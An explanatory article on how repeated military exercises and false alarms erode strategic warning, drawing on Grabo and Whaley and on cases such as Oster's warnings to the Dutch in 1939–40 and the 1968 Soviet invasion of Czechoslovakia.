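# Desensitizing warning systems through repeated exercises and false alarms

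## What warning systems watch for and why false alarms matter

A military warning system is the set of people, sensors and procedures a government uses to try to detect an attack early enough to respond. Observers watch for signs such as troops massing on a border, reservists reporting for duty and ships putting to sea. If these movements repeatedly end with everyone going home a few weeks later, observers may stop treating them as signs of war, and an army that cannot hide its preparations can then make them openly. Sometimes a state causes this deliberately by exercising near a border until its neighbours grow used to it. Often it is unintended and results from a run of false alarms. The best-known case is the Egyptian attack across the Suez Canal in October 1973. Israel's senior officers took the preparations for another annual exercise until the day before the attack.

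Warning became a separate branch of intelligence only in the late 1940s, during the Berlin blockade and other early crises of the Cold War. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States set up an interagency Watch Committee, which met every week for 25 years to judge whether a hostile state was preparing to attack. The clearest public account of the method is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), in which Cynthia Grabo, the committee's senior researcher, condensed the classified handbooks she had written for American analysts in the early 1970s.

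### From the border to the leader's desk

The work begins with collectors, who may be satellite operators, radio eavesdroppers, diplomats or spies. Intelligence agencies draw up lists of indicators for them to look for. An indicator is an observable event, such as a call-up of reservists, that is more likely if an opponent is preparing an attack. Grabo uses "indicator" for a step that an opponent might take, and "indication" for a report that the step is under way. American agencies began compiling such lists in about 1948. They drew on what any army must do before it fights, the doctrine of the particular army, and what that army did in its last real crisis. The lists grew long, and a single heading, such as the mobilization of manpower, might cover a dozen separate actions.

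No set number of indicators means that war is coming. Grabo cautions that even a large mobilization involves only a small part of a full indicator list, and that collectors will see only some of that part. She adds that ticking off items has never produced a warning. The most important difficulty here is that exercises also call up reservists, fill trains with tanks and send generals to the front, so most indicators appear before manoeuvres as well as before attacks. Analysts would like discriminating indicators, which are common before real attacks and rare in exercises, but these are hard to identify and often hard to observe.

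Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes warning as a chain of four links, borrowed from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. Intelligence services must detect what the enemy is doing, analysts must correctly judge how likely an attack is, a political leader or commander must decide to act, and the action must help. A failure at any link is enough for surprise. In November 1950, for instance, about ten days before the main Chinese offensive in Korea, the American interagency committee judged that a major Chinese intervention was likely, but nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border. By Grabo's standard the warning had failed, because a warning counts only when it reaches someone who can act and that person acts on it.

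Warnings also differ in how much time they leave. Strategic warning is a judgment that an opponent is probably preparing to attack, made early enough for governments to act. It can come weeks or months ahead and need not include a date. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is about to begin or has begun, usually leaving hours or minutes to respond, as when a radar operator sees bombers on the way. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, would retire both terms because analysts and scholars use them in contradictory ways. The difference in time still matters, because a country that relies on reservists needs days to bring its army to strength, and tactical warning comes too late for that. Repeated exercises harm strategic warning most.

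### Misses, false alarms and the price of an alert

A warning system can fail in two ways. A miss is an attack that comes with no warning, or with one that nobody heeded. A false alarm is a warning or alert that is not followed by an attack, whether because the opponent never planned one, postponed it, or backed off after seeing the alert.

If a country's neighbour masses troops on the border fifty times in twenty years and intends to attack on two of those occasions, a government that mobilizes every time meets both attacks and has forty-eight false alarms. The government could instead mobilize only when the neighbour also moves ammunition forward and sets up field hospitals. If that happens three times, and one of the three is a real attack, false alarms fall from forty-eight to two, but the government misses the other attack because the neighbour hid its hospitals or did without them.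 Exercises and preparations for attack can look alike from outside, so any cut-off misclassifies some cases. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better evidence can reduce both.

There are practical reasons not to accept the forty-eight false alarms, even though a miss can do great harm. Grabo gives several in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), a short guide for lay readers. Large-scale mobilization is expensive, disrupts the economy and frightens the population. It may deter an undecided opponent, but it may also convince that opponent to strike first, or start a round of measures and countermeasures that ends in a war neither side wanted. Where both sides have nuclear weapons, she thinks the fear of provoking war could outweigh the fear of surprise. According to Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, Israel's leaders received warnings in 1973 but hesitated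 to mobilize, partly because it would hurt the economy and partly because it might push Egypt and Syria towards war.

Every government therefore has an alert threshold, stated or not, above which it considers the probability of attack high enough to make an alert worthwhile. This threshold need not be high. Grabo supposes that if American officials in early December 1941 had estimated only a 10 per cent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, they would probably have dispersed the fleet, since moving some ships is a small burden compared with losing them. She objects just as firmly to reporting the worst case every time, because analysts who do so lose their credibility and their usefulness.

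Careful analysts also raise false alarms, because armies postpone attacks for many reasons, such as when units arrive late, the ground is too wet, someone leaks the date, or a mediator steps in. Better intelligence leads to earlier warnings, which then go unconfirmed for longer. A poor service that noticed nothing until the last week would have fewer false alarms on its record.

### Cover, conditioning and accident

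Harmless-looking military activity can mislead an observer in several ways, and the differences matter when someone later asks whether a surprise was planned.

Cover is a harmless explanation for military activity that nobody could hide. Grabo lists it as one of five means of achieving surprise. The others are security, meaning secrecy about the preparations; political deception, such as false assurances or sham negotiations; active military deception, such as dummy equipment, feints and invented radio traffic; and confusion, meaning a flood of contradictory reports. Many active ruses are poorly suited to the opening attack of a war because they arouse suspicion where there was none, and secrecy alone rarely hides a large build-up. That leaves false statements, and the most common one throughout history, Grabo writes, has been that the troops are on manoeuvres. This is plausible because armies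 do have to train, and an exercise accounts for nearly everything a watcher might notice. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union announced a series of "exercises" while it assembled the force that invaded Czechoslovakia.

Conditioning means repeating a threatening but harmless activity so that observers come to expect nothing to follow it. According to Copple, Egypt held its annual Tahrir exercises near the canal from the late 1960s to make a yearly surge of troops look normal. Grabo does not list repetition separately among her five methods of deception, and it works differently from them. She argues that deception must be rare to work, because a state that lies often is soon disbelieved. Conditioning avoids this limit because the state describes every exercise truthfully except the last, when observers have had years of reason to believe the same explanation.

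False alarms can occur without deception. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–1940, so warnings that were right when an informant passed them on looked wrong a week later. Unreliable sources can also cause false alarms. Grabo recalls that in 1950 a mass of spurious reports about Chinese intentions hindered analysis of the coming intervention in Korea. She suspects that most of them came from people who made a business of selling intelligence rather than from a plan by Beijing.

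Repeated harmless exercises can look the same to an observer whether the other army is training, trying to intimidate or preparing a trap. A state may also begin exercising for ordinary reasons and discover later that the habit is useful for hiding an attack. Proof of deliberate conditioning has to come from the attacker's side, from orders, memoirs or captured plans, because an observer can become complacent without anyone intending it.

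### What repetition does to the observer

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning after earlier warnings of the same kind proved false. The description is accurate, but it covers several changes that need different remedies.

Repeated exercises may lead observers to lower their estimate of the chance of attack. If a neighbour has exercised on the border for nine autumns and never attacked, the tenth exercise probably is harmless, and an analyst who ignored the record would judge the risk less accurately. The reasoning fails when the neighbour has built the record to make observers expect no attack. It can also fail less noticeably, through a shifting baseline, when observers compare this year's exercise only with last year's and not with the empty border of ten years ago. Grabo holds that the greater the departure from normal military behaviour, the more probable an attack becomes.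 Repeated exercises can weaken this rule by changing what observers consider normal.

Alternatively, the estimate may stay the same while the alert threshold rises, because earlier alerts cost money or damaged credibility. Grabo gives a clear example. In the autumn of 1969 North Vietnamese troops began moving early towards the Plain of Jars in northern Laos, and American intelligence forecast a major offensive. It repeated the forecast for eight consecutive weeks. The analysts then dropped it, though they still believed it, because readers had begun to question a prediction that kept failing to come true and the warning was losing its effect. Analysts renewed the forecast in mid-January on new evidence, and the offensive came in mid-February, four months after the first prediction. When the same division moved up again in 1971, analysts predicted attacks but mostly avoided calling them imminent,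 perhaps because they were being prudent about dates or perhaps because of the earlier embarrassment.

Attention may also fade. Officers skim reports that they used to read, a post stands half-manned over a holiday, and nobody asks follow-up questions. Psychologists call the basic process habituation, the decline of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. They have studied it extensively in the laboratory. It need not involve any judgment about the enemy. An officer asked for the odds of an attack might give the same answer as a year before, and still not have looked at the morning's photographs.

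In historical cases, these changes leave different evidence. Lower estimates appear in written assessments, a higher threshold in warnings that officials read, believed to some degree and declined to act on, and lost attention in unread messages and unasked questions. The evidence is often mixed. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their European colleagues, who dismissed them as hawks. Ikani attributes this partly to cry-wolf fatigue, but also to prejudice against the messengers and to several countries' energy trade with Russia. Any of these could have led the colleagues to dismiss the warnings, so the case cannot show how much repetition contributed.

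### Warnings that defeat themselves

Some apparent false alarms are self-defeating warnings, which are correct but look false afterwards because the response to them deters the attack. Ikani quotes the intelligence writer Mary McCarthy's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". Grabo makes a related point about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States refrained from attacking the Soviet missile bases only because Moscow thought an attack likely and agreed to remove the missiles. A Soviet official who had warned of an American strike would have been right, even though no strike came.

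When no attack follows an alert, the alert may have prevented one, so counting false alarms is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. A government that finds nothing followed nineteen of its last twenty alerts will be tempted to raise its threshold, even though some of those nineteen may have prevented attacks, which would be a reason to keep it low. A warning service, meanwhile, can claim that any false alarm prevented an attack, and usually nobody can check without the opponent's archives. Ikani proposes judging a warning in stages, by whether analysts understood the threat, whether the message reached the right people in time, and whether those people took it seriously. A warning can do well at every stage and still be followed by no attack, or by one that nobody could have prevented.

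### Waiting for certainty

A government tired of false alarms can wait until the evidence leaves no doubt, but Copple thinks American planners rely on this far too much. At one planning session Copple attended, officers spent more than ninety minutes trying to define an unambiguous warning of war and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple wants military plans to assume that warning will be ambiguous, and to respond to an opponent's posture and readiness without waiting for proof that it has decided on war.

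Pearl Harbor is one of Copple's two main cases. The US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941, the Americans knew that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, and radar operators on Oahu detected the incoming aircraft about an hour before the attack. According to Copple, the commanders in Hawaii were waiting for a clearer warning. The case only partly fits Copple's argument. Navy analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya, so the commanders may have been looking in the wrong place as much as waiting for certainty.

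A stronger reason not to wait is that a warning can come too late. Ikani draws on James Wirtz's study of the 1968 Tet Offensive for the idea that every warning has a critical point, after which it loses value because the defender can no longer mobilize or move in time. Evidence tends to be firmest close to the attack, when the defender has the least time to act on it.

Acting on ambiguous evidence also has a difficulty, though, which conditioning exploits. An army that exercises every autumn adopts a threatening posture every autumn, so a defender who responds to such a posture will go on alert every year. Copple does not estimate the burden of those alerts or how long a government would keep them up. Grabo offers a partial solution, which is to have responses that are easy enough to repeat. Returning to the fleet at Pearl Harbor, she argues that the Navy would have saved its ships by dispersing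 them routinely, even if every estimate of Japanese intentions had been wrong.

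## The postponed attacks of 1939–1940 and the arithmetic of false alarms

Even an exact warning from an excellent source can lose credibility through repetition. Between November 1939 and May 1940, a German officer gave the Dutch nearly every date on which Hitler meant to attack Western Europe. Hitler kept postponing the attack, often at the last minute. Grabo's *Strategic Warning* repeats a count of 29 postponements. By the time the officer passed on the right date, some recipients had stopped believing him.

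### Oster's dates

The officer was Colonel Hans Oster, deputy head of German counterintelligence and a determined opponent of Hitler. His contact was Major Gijsbertus Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, whom he had known since 1936. Sas described their dealings to a Dutch commission of inquiry in 1948, and APuZ (1955), a German journal of politics and history, reconstructed the story from his testimony.

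At first the warnings concerned only Belgium. On 9 October 1939 Sas told the Belgian ambassador, Jacques Davignon, that the German general staff was studying a march through Belgium that would avoid the Netherlands. *Long prologue catastrophe 10 mai 1940* (Vanwelkenhuyzen, 2021) quotes Davignon's dispatch to Brussels, which advised taking the report seriously whether or not it was genuine. Later that month Oster told Sas that the Netherlands was also a target.

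Shortly before 8 November, Oster supplied the first date, 12 November, and Sas carried it to The Hague in person. The date was correct when Sas received it, but Hitler's staff had begun issuing postponement orders on 7 November. In its orders, the German Supreme Command of the Armed Forces (1939) gave ordinary reasons for the delays. In December the staff set 1 January as the earliest possible date and arranged Christmas leave to fit. On 27 December it postponed the attack again because of the weather.

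Oster reported the postponements too, but the officers in The Hague could not make sense of them. As date after date passed, they came to doubt Sas, their own attaché. They had good reason to reconsider in April. On the 3rd, Oster told Sas that Germany would move against Denmark and Norway on the 9th. Sas informed his government, then tried to warn the two countries through a Danish colleague and a Norwegian diplomat. The warning reached Copenhagen but apparently not Oslo, and Germany invaded on the day Oster had named.

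This success did not restore Sas's standing. On 3 May Oster told him that the western attack was only days away, but advised him not to report it yet, because no date was fixed and the Dutch would not believe him. The next day the foreign minister cabled Sas that the Vatican had also mentioned a possible invasion, and asked for a new report. At Sas's suggestion, the Dutch envoy in Berlin answered that the invasion would come in the middle of the following week, but Wednesday 8 May passed without an attack.

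### The last warning

Hitler settled on 10 May only on the evening of 7 May, and Oster learned of it the next day, so Grabo's claim that Oster gave a week's notice of the date cannot be right. Oster told Sas the date at seven in the evening on 9 May, and even then he warned that Hitler might call off the attack, as he had before. After dinner together, they walked to the high command's offices, where Sas waited outside. Oster came back after twenty minutes and said there had been no counter-order.

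Sas told the Belgian attaché and telephoned the war ministry in The Hague with a prearranged code, "Letter 210", in which the last two digits gave the day. About an hour and a half later the head of the Dutch foreign intelligence section rang back. He sounded doubtful, and asked about an operation Sas's wife was supposedly having and whether Sas had consulted all the doctors. Sas, furious at having to repeat the message on a line the Germans were sure to be tapping, said he had spoken to all of them and the operation would take place at dawn.

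Grabo writes that the Dutch ignored the warnings and failed even to alert their forces. But their foreign minister, Eelco van Kleffens, writes in *The Bolt from the Blue* that the war office telephoned him at about half past nine, Dutch time, with the message "Tomorrow at dawn; hold tight," and that every soldier was already at his post. That night the authorities also put machine guns on the roads into The Hague, blew up minor bridges in the south-east and rounded up thousands of German residents. They had never carried out such a roundup before, and he knew it would embarrass the government if this was another false alarm.

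Van Kleffens was defending his government's conduct, so he had reason to stress its readiness. A contemporary newspaper report, *Holland Fully Prepared*, supports him in part. It reported about 600,000 men under arms and a general cancellation of army leave, which the government had since eased slightly. The effect of the earlier false alarms is clearer in the ministers' hopes. Reports from the frontier conflicted, some troops seemed to be moving away, and the Germans were said to be holding large manoeuvres between Cleves and Cologne. The ministers wondered whether the target might be the Balkans. They went to bed at about half past two, and before four o'clock German aircraft were bombing Dutch airfields.

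The neighbours responded differently to much the same history. The Belgians put their forces on general alert, even though Sas had been passing them his warnings since October. The French had also had several false alarms, and according to Grabo their commanders seem to have ignored a firm advisory from French intelligence on 9 May that the attack would come the next day. A long run of wrong dates therefore did not by itself determine how a government would react.

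### Korea and Laos

The Dutch had a good source, but American agencies had less to go on in the year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. They received about one report a month that the North would attack on a particular date, and they gave the June report no more credence than the others. Grabo thinks they had no reason to, since all the reports were of uncertain origin, and she suspects that North Korean or Soviet intelligence planted most or all of them. The agencies also failed because they collected little intelligence on North Korea, not expecting an attack, and mistook the final troop movements for exercises.

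A few people did expect the invasion. Grabo recalls a later meeting at which someone pointed out that analysts working from indicators had correctly forecast it. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

In Laos in 1969, forecasters stopped predicting a North Vietnamese attack after eight weeks, although they still believed it would come. In the later weeks they had already weakened the prediction by adding that the attack would come when the North Vietnamese had solved their supply problems. People who knew the area were not surprised by the four-month wait, because the North Vietnamese routinely rehearsed each offensive in detail and were almost always slow to start.

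### Whaley's count

Three cases are too few to show whether false alarms usually lead to surprise. In *Stratagem*, the American deception scholar Barton Whaley (1969) tried to find out by counting. He collected every case he knew of between 1914 and 1968 in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle, a total of 68 cases from 16 wars. He added 47 selected examples of tactical surprise or deception and 53 operations that involved neither.

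Whaley found that attackers often miss their planned dates. Of 162 operations with a set date, about 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent started early and 51 per cent started on time. He counted an operation as on time whenever he lacked information, so the true share of delays is probably higher. Weather and administrative trouble were the main causes. Delay helped the attacker only a little, as 65 per cent of the late operations achieved surprise, compared with 58 per cent of those on schedule. Seven of the eight early operations also achieved surprise.

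His figures on false alerts point the same way as the Dutch story.

| False alerts before the attack | Operations | Achieved surprise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 143 | 85 (59%) |
| One | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Two or more | 10 | 9 (90%) |

Surprise increased with the number of false alerts, but this trend is based on twenty operations. Whaley counted the invasions of the Netherlands, Belgium and France separately, so a single German plan accounts for three of the seventeen surprises that followed false alerts. Five times as many surprises occurred without any false alert.

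The way he chose his cases matters more. He looked for surprise and deception, and he says that operations with neither are grossly under-represented. He also relied on published histories, and a historian explaining a surprise is more likely to mention earlier false alarms than one describing an attack that everybody expected. Nearly all his cases are attacks that took place, so his count cannot show how often a threatened attack never comes, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to respond to another alarm.

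Whaley also noticed that in at least five of the seventeen cases, some of the failed warnings had been genuine, but the attacker had postponed the operation. He names Oster, the Soviet spy Richard Sorge, and Rudolf Rössler, who passed on German secrets from Switzerland, as excellent sources who lost credibility over accurate reports just before they delivered the warnings that mattered.

### When an alert stops paying

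Disbelief after many wrong dates can be reasonable. Suppose an observer has no prior view of the chance of attack on a warned date, treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assumes the chance is the same for each date. Averaged over all those values, the probability that *n* dates in a row pass quietly is 1/(*n*+1), and the probability that *n*+1 do is 1/(*n*+2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next date will also be quiet after *n* quiet ones, which is (*n*+1)/(*n*+2). The chance of attack on that date is therefore 1/(*n*+2).

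An alert has a cost *C* and, if the attack comes, prevents a loss *L*. It is worthwhile on average when the chance of attack is greater than *C*/*L*, the alert threshold. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 1 in 20. After 18 dates have passed without an attack, the chance has fallen to exactly 1 in 20, and the observer is indifferent between staying on alert and standing down. After the 19th, the observer stands down. If officials in The Hague had heard of 28 of the abandoned dates, their estimate for the next would have been 1 in 30.

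By the same calculation, an observer with this threshold would have stayed on alert in both of Grabo's shorter cases. After eight quiet weeks, the chance of the Laos offensive coming in the ninth was still 1 in 10, and after a year of monthly reports, the chance of a Korean attack was about 1 in 14. The Korean figure is less reliable, though, because it assumes the North really set the dates given in reports of doubtful origin.

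### What the sum leaves out

The calculation applies only to the next date. A government also wants to know whether an attack is coming at all, and the same model gives a very different figure for that.

| Warned dates already passed | Chance that the next brings the attack | Chance that at least one of the next 30 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (50%) | 30/31 (97%) |
| 8 | 1/10 (10%) | 30/39 (77%) |
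| 18 | 1/20 (5%) | 30/49 (61%) |
| 28 | 1/30 (3%) | 30/59 (51%) |

After 28 quiet dates, the observer is right to think that tomorrow will probably be quiet too, but would be badly wrong to conclude that the danger has gone. The chance of attack on the next date and the chance over the whole period call for different precautions. Calling a new alert for each of the next 30 dates, until the attack came, would take about 21 alerts on average to prevent an expected loss equivalent to about 10. A single lasting measure that covered the whole period, such as keeping troops in prepared positions, would be worthwhile if it were no more burdensome than ten alerts.

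The observer should also count the source's successes. If the Dutch had added Oster's correct date for Norway to the 28 failures, the same rule would have given the next date a 2 in 31 chance, or about 6 per cent. That is above the threshold of 1 in 20, so counting the one accurate warning in April would have justified an alert in May.

The assumption that every date carries the same chance is even weaker, because it treats a postponed plan like an abandoned one. Hitler's army stayed near the frontier while his staff waited for better weather, and Whaley's figures show that delay is normal in attacks that do take place. If an observer is sure that the attack will come on one of 30 equally likely dates, and 28 pass without one, the chance for the 29th is 1 in 2. The same 28 dates can support an estimate of 1 in 30 or 1 in 2, depending on whether the observer believes that the plan has been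 abandoned. Counting dates cannot show whether it has, but evidence such as the position of the troops can shift the odds.

The calculation also fails if the attacker knows about it. An attacker who can guess the defender's threshold can work out how many false alarms will take the defender past it, 19 in the example. Oster reported his dates in good faith and the delays were accidental, but a state could produce the same record on purpose, as Egypt is often said to have done with its mobilizations before 1973. If a deceiver and a state with no plan to attack would both produce 19 quiet dates, those dates are no evidence of which one the defender faces.

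A deceptive state would still have to decide when to use its advantage. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considers means of surprise such as double agents, broken codes and sudden changes in standard procedure, which a state usually risks exposing when it uses them. His model aims to tell a rational leader when to take that risk and when to save the resource for something more important. A reputation for harmless manoeuvres is such a resource, since a single attack destroys it. A careful attacker would therefore keep the exercises harmless until a great deal was at stake, then attack. The defender's long run of correct predictions would come from low-stakes occasions and mislead him when the stakes were high. Axelrod similarly concludes that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He adds that better observation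 may increase the scope for deception, which makes sense here because an opponent can be conditioned only by what he sees.

### Whether an attack is coming, and when

Grabo's answer is to stop treating warning as a forecast of the date. The official American definition when she wrote referred to hostilities that "may be imminent", and a 1966 national estimate predicted that warning would come only a few hours ahead, if at all. She thought this emphasis on timing was mistaken, because an army's large movements of troops and supplies are nearly impossible to hide but can be finished weeks before the attack. The last steps, such as holding staff conferences, issuing ammunition and giving the final orders, are small and easy to conceal. The date is also the easiest part of a plan to change. Analysts therefore have a good chance of judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack, less chance of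 judging when the preparations will be complete, and the least chance of naming the day.

Her example of this working is the Soviet attack on the Japanese army in Manchuria in August 1945. The Japanese watched the build-up for seven months and correctly concluded that the Soviet Union would attack and would be ready to do so at any time after 1 August. They had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8 August. An analyst judged on predicting the date would have failed, even though the Japanese had known for weeks that an attack was coming.

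Leaders can fairly object that they have to act on particular days. A government cannot keep its reservists from their jobs indefinitely, and a minister who hears that an attack is probable will ask how long the alert must last. A former American intelligence officer also notes in The Cipher Brief that someone who acts on a warning that proves wrong faces visible personal consequences, including the "cried wolf" label, while the blame for failing to act is spread widely. The same writer's corporate intelligence team forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to within a day, and the company moved its people out in time.

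A date is useful when one is available, and a company can move its staff more easily than a country can keep its army mobilized. But dates are still unreliable, and a government that insists on them will receive false alarms like those that ruined Sas's credibility. Even with an excellent source, the Netherlands received the correct date only on the evening before the attack, which left enough time to arrest suspects and blow up a few bridges. If Van Kleffens is right that the troops were already at their posts, they were there because the government had kept them ready through months of wrong dates.

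## The manoeuvres before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968

On the night of 20–21 August 1968 the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia. Soviet troops had been gathering around the country since the spring, and for much of that time Moscow said they were on exercises. Western governments had no source like Oster to give them a date, but they could see much of the build-up, and at the start of August American analysts correctly judged that the force was ready to invade. When it did not invade at once, they relaxed. The exercises do little to explain this, because the June exercise made observers more nervous and the ones Moscow announced later were mostly mobilization under another name.

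Alexander Dubček became head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968. His government ended censorship, made travel easier and promised real elections, and some people suggested legalizing non-communist parties. This period of reform became known as the Prague Spring. Soviet leaders feared that it would spread, and wall slogans in Poland already called for a Polish Dubček. The Soviets also had military worries. According to the overview in the CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, the Czechoslovak army would have led the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, into southern Germany in a war with NATO. Since the 1950s, Moscow had also asked to station troops in the country, but Czechoslovak governments had always refused. An in-house history by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ranks this military concern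 above the political one (Cryptologic Almanac, *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*).

### Troops on the border and the June exercise

In late March the Soviet Union concentrated forces along the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, shortly before a summit in Dresden at which its leaders set limits on Dubček's reforms. American analysts saw this as a precaution. On 9 May the CIA reported that Soviet troops south of Kraków were moving towards Czechoslovakia. It counted 39 divisions that Moscow could use for an intervention, but concluded that the Soviet leaders were making a show of force to make Prague slow its reforms. By the end of May nine divisions and three army headquarters stood just north and east of the country.

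On 24 May the Warsaw Pact announced exercises in Poland and Czechoslovakia for June, and the first foreign troops crossed the border a week later. The main exercise, Šumava, was named after the mountains on the West German frontier. It began on 18 or 20 June, depending on the account, and ended on 30 June. Officially it practised command and communications. In the scenario, Soviet, Polish, East German and Hungarian forces invaded Czechoslovakia from three directions, while Czechoslovak troops played the part of NATO and defended the country alone. Cryptologic Almanac calls this a dress rehearsal for August, when the invaders also came from three directions. Moscow had not yet decided to invade, however, so the exercise was at most a rehearsal for a possible invasion.

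Moscow did little to make the Šumava exercise look harmless. FBIS's *Soviet Propaganda on the Warsaw Pact* (1968), a report by the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, describes an exceptional publicity campaign that began in May. Soviet media denounced Western talk of intervention as slander, but never clearly denied that the exercise would be larger than announced. It covered more territory and involved more countries' armies than announced. When it ended, Moscow would not say plainly when the troops would go home. FBIS concluded that the exercise was a form of pressure on Prague, and that the Czechoslovaks understood this.

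The troops left slowly. In July CIA analysts wrote that there was no longer any pretence that the Soviet units were leaving on time, and that the Czechoslovaks had to negotiate their removal. The Czechoslovak defence minister said that 35 per cent of the foreign forces had gone, while the Pact's Soviet commander had reportedly proposed another exercise for the following month. The analysts thought the Soviet Union had, in a real sense, already intervened. On 23 July Czechoslovak officers still counted 5,000 to 6,000 Soviet soldiers in the country. The NSA's historians say the Pact's forces stayed until mid-July. That is probably true of most of them, but the timeline published by the CIA has the last leaving on 3 August.

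### A mobilization under another name

On 23 July Moscow announced a large exercise in the western Soviet Union for its "rear services", the units that supply, transport and repair an army. From Latvia to Ukraine, the authorities called up reservists and took vehicles from civilian work, and on 30 July they extended the exercise to Poland and East Germany. Grabo holds that none of the exercises announced in July and August was genuine, and that the only real activity was the mobilization and deployment of the invasion force. A supply exercise was a good choice of cover because it gave Moscow a plausible reason to call up drivers and fill trains.

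The cover did not hide much from the CIA. In a memorandum of 2 August, its military analysts explained why the July activity was more serious than earlier activity. Soviet divisions and armies consisted mostly of combat troops and relied for supplies on the front, the level of command above them. Except in East Germany, fronts had few working support units in peacetime. A division could travel a long way without this support but could not fight for more than a few days. The units that had threatened Czechoslovakia in May and June lacked it, so the analysts had taken them mainly for a show of force.

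The July call-up was meant to provide that support, and the analysts knew of no peacetime precedent for it. They thought it could sustain twice as many Soviet ground troops in Eastern Europe. Five field armies now stood near the Czechoslovak border, and within two weeks the Soviet Union had increased its tactical air forces in the area by 70 per cent. The analysts concluded that the Soviet high command had completed enough preparations to intervene if the political leaders thought it necessary.

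There were also reports that five Polish divisions were at a high state of readiness, that parts of three East German divisions had moved into closed areas south of Berlin, and that four Soviet divisions in Hungary were taking to the field. According to the CIA, most American analysts still expected Moscow to hold back. On 17 July the agency's Office of National Estimates had told Director Richard Helms that it could not foresee what event would trigger an intervention, and that suitable concessions from Dubček would remove the need for one.

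### The letdown

Within three weeks Dubček seemed to have made those concessions. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met from 29 July to 1 August at Čierna nad Tisou, on the border. On 3 August the leaders of the Pact issued a joint declaration at Bratislava that affirmed socialist principles and glossed over the disagreements. The last of the Šumava troops left. The Soviet press stopped attacking Prague, and most members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, went on holiday near the Black Sea.

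Grabo describes the effect as a "letdown". American assessments almost immediately put less stress on the Soviet ability to invade, though that ability was still growing. Supply traffic remained heavy, and substantial forces from the Baltic and Belorussian military districts kept moving into Poland during the first half of August. Moscow did not declare the rear services exercise over until 10 August. An air defence exercise began the next day, and Moscow also announced a communications exercise.

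The titles of the CIA's regular reports reflect the change of mood. The document list in the CIA's *Strategic Warning and the Role of Intelligence* includes "Political life returns to normal in Czechoslovakia" and "Czechoslovakia Wins Respite From the USSR" between the entries for the Bratislava meeting and the invasion. Titles are crude evidence, and "respite" leaves room for the trouble to return. But officials also behaved as if the danger had passed. According to Time's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had put off a holiday because of the earlier tension, but had left for Venice by the time of the invasion.

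American intelligence was also without its best source in these weeks. A photographic satellite was in orbit, but the canister carrying its film was not recovered until after the invasion. The pictures showed airfields packed with aircraft, and Soviet vehicles marked with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. The CIA's overview plays down this gap, since by the end of July plenty of other evidence showed that the Pact had mobilized. Had they arrived in time, though, the pictures could have shown that the force was in place in mid-August, when attention had drifted.

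The Politburo decided to invade on 18 August, and Soviet military radio went silent across Central Europe. On 20 August Helms learned from a news agency report that the Soviet leaders had been summoned to Moscow for an urgent meeting. Considering this alongside the military alert, he and two senior analysts concluded that an invasion was the most likely explanation. Helms told President Lyndon Johnson the same day, but Johnson thought the meeting was about the United States. Helms did not know that Washington and Moscow were due to announce arms talks the next day.

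Soviet special forces landed at Prague's airport at eleven that night, local time, and shortly afterwards artificial "snow" covered the Prague area on NATO radar screens. Ground forces crossed the border at about midnight. Estimates of the invading force range from 250,000 to 300,000 men.

### Whether the CIA gave a warning

A week later, officers at NATO headquarters conceded that the Warsaw Pact had scored a "tactical victory". They praised its camouflage and the speed of its divisions, and said that Moscow had moved units out of the western Soviet Union unnoticed. The alliance's Military Committee found that "not a single evaluation" had predicted the invasion, according to Spiegel Online's *The West was caught by surprise when Soviet tanks crushed the Prague Spring* (2008), which drew on NATO's archives. The Americans, at least, had noticed some movement, as the CIA had evidence that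 troops from the western Soviet Union began entering Poland on about 28 July.

Others credit the CIA with a clear warning. After the agency released about 500 documents, Johnstone wrote in *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968*, a Radio Prague report, that the CIA had warned on 2 August that an invasion could come two weeks later. This seems to misread the memorandum, which gave two weeks as the time the Soviet preparations had already taken. Helms's conversation with Johnson is better evidence, because Helms did say that an invasion was probable, though only hours before it began. Donald Steury, the CIA historian who wrote the agency's overview, argues more carefully that accurate strategic warning had been coming in all summer and that the agency never withdrew it, though he accepts that the calm in August may have left much of the intelligence community surprised.

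Grabo agrees that the evidence was excellent. She criticizes the analysts, who reported clearly that the Soviet Union could invade, for putting off a judgment on whether it would. They seemed to expect more specific evidence if an invasion was close, although past crises gave them little reason to expect it. Afterwards many people, including some policymakers, blamed the collectors, whose work she considers outstanding.

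An American review drafted in November 1968 largely supports her on the facts. It found that analysts had distinguished the small deployments in May from the June exercise and from the mobilization that followed, and had clearly reported that the Soviets were able to intervene. They could not report when Moscow decided to do so, when the troops received their orders or when they began to move.

The NSA's historians answer "yes and no" to the question of whether US intelligence failed before the invasion. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, and David McManis, the deputy chief of the White House Situation Room, were convinced that an invasion was imminent but felt they could not predict the date. According to Cryptologic Almanac, one scholar thinks the Defense Intelligence Agency's later warning system would almost certainly have produced a warning report by 19 August. In 1968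 the agencies had no established way of issuing one.

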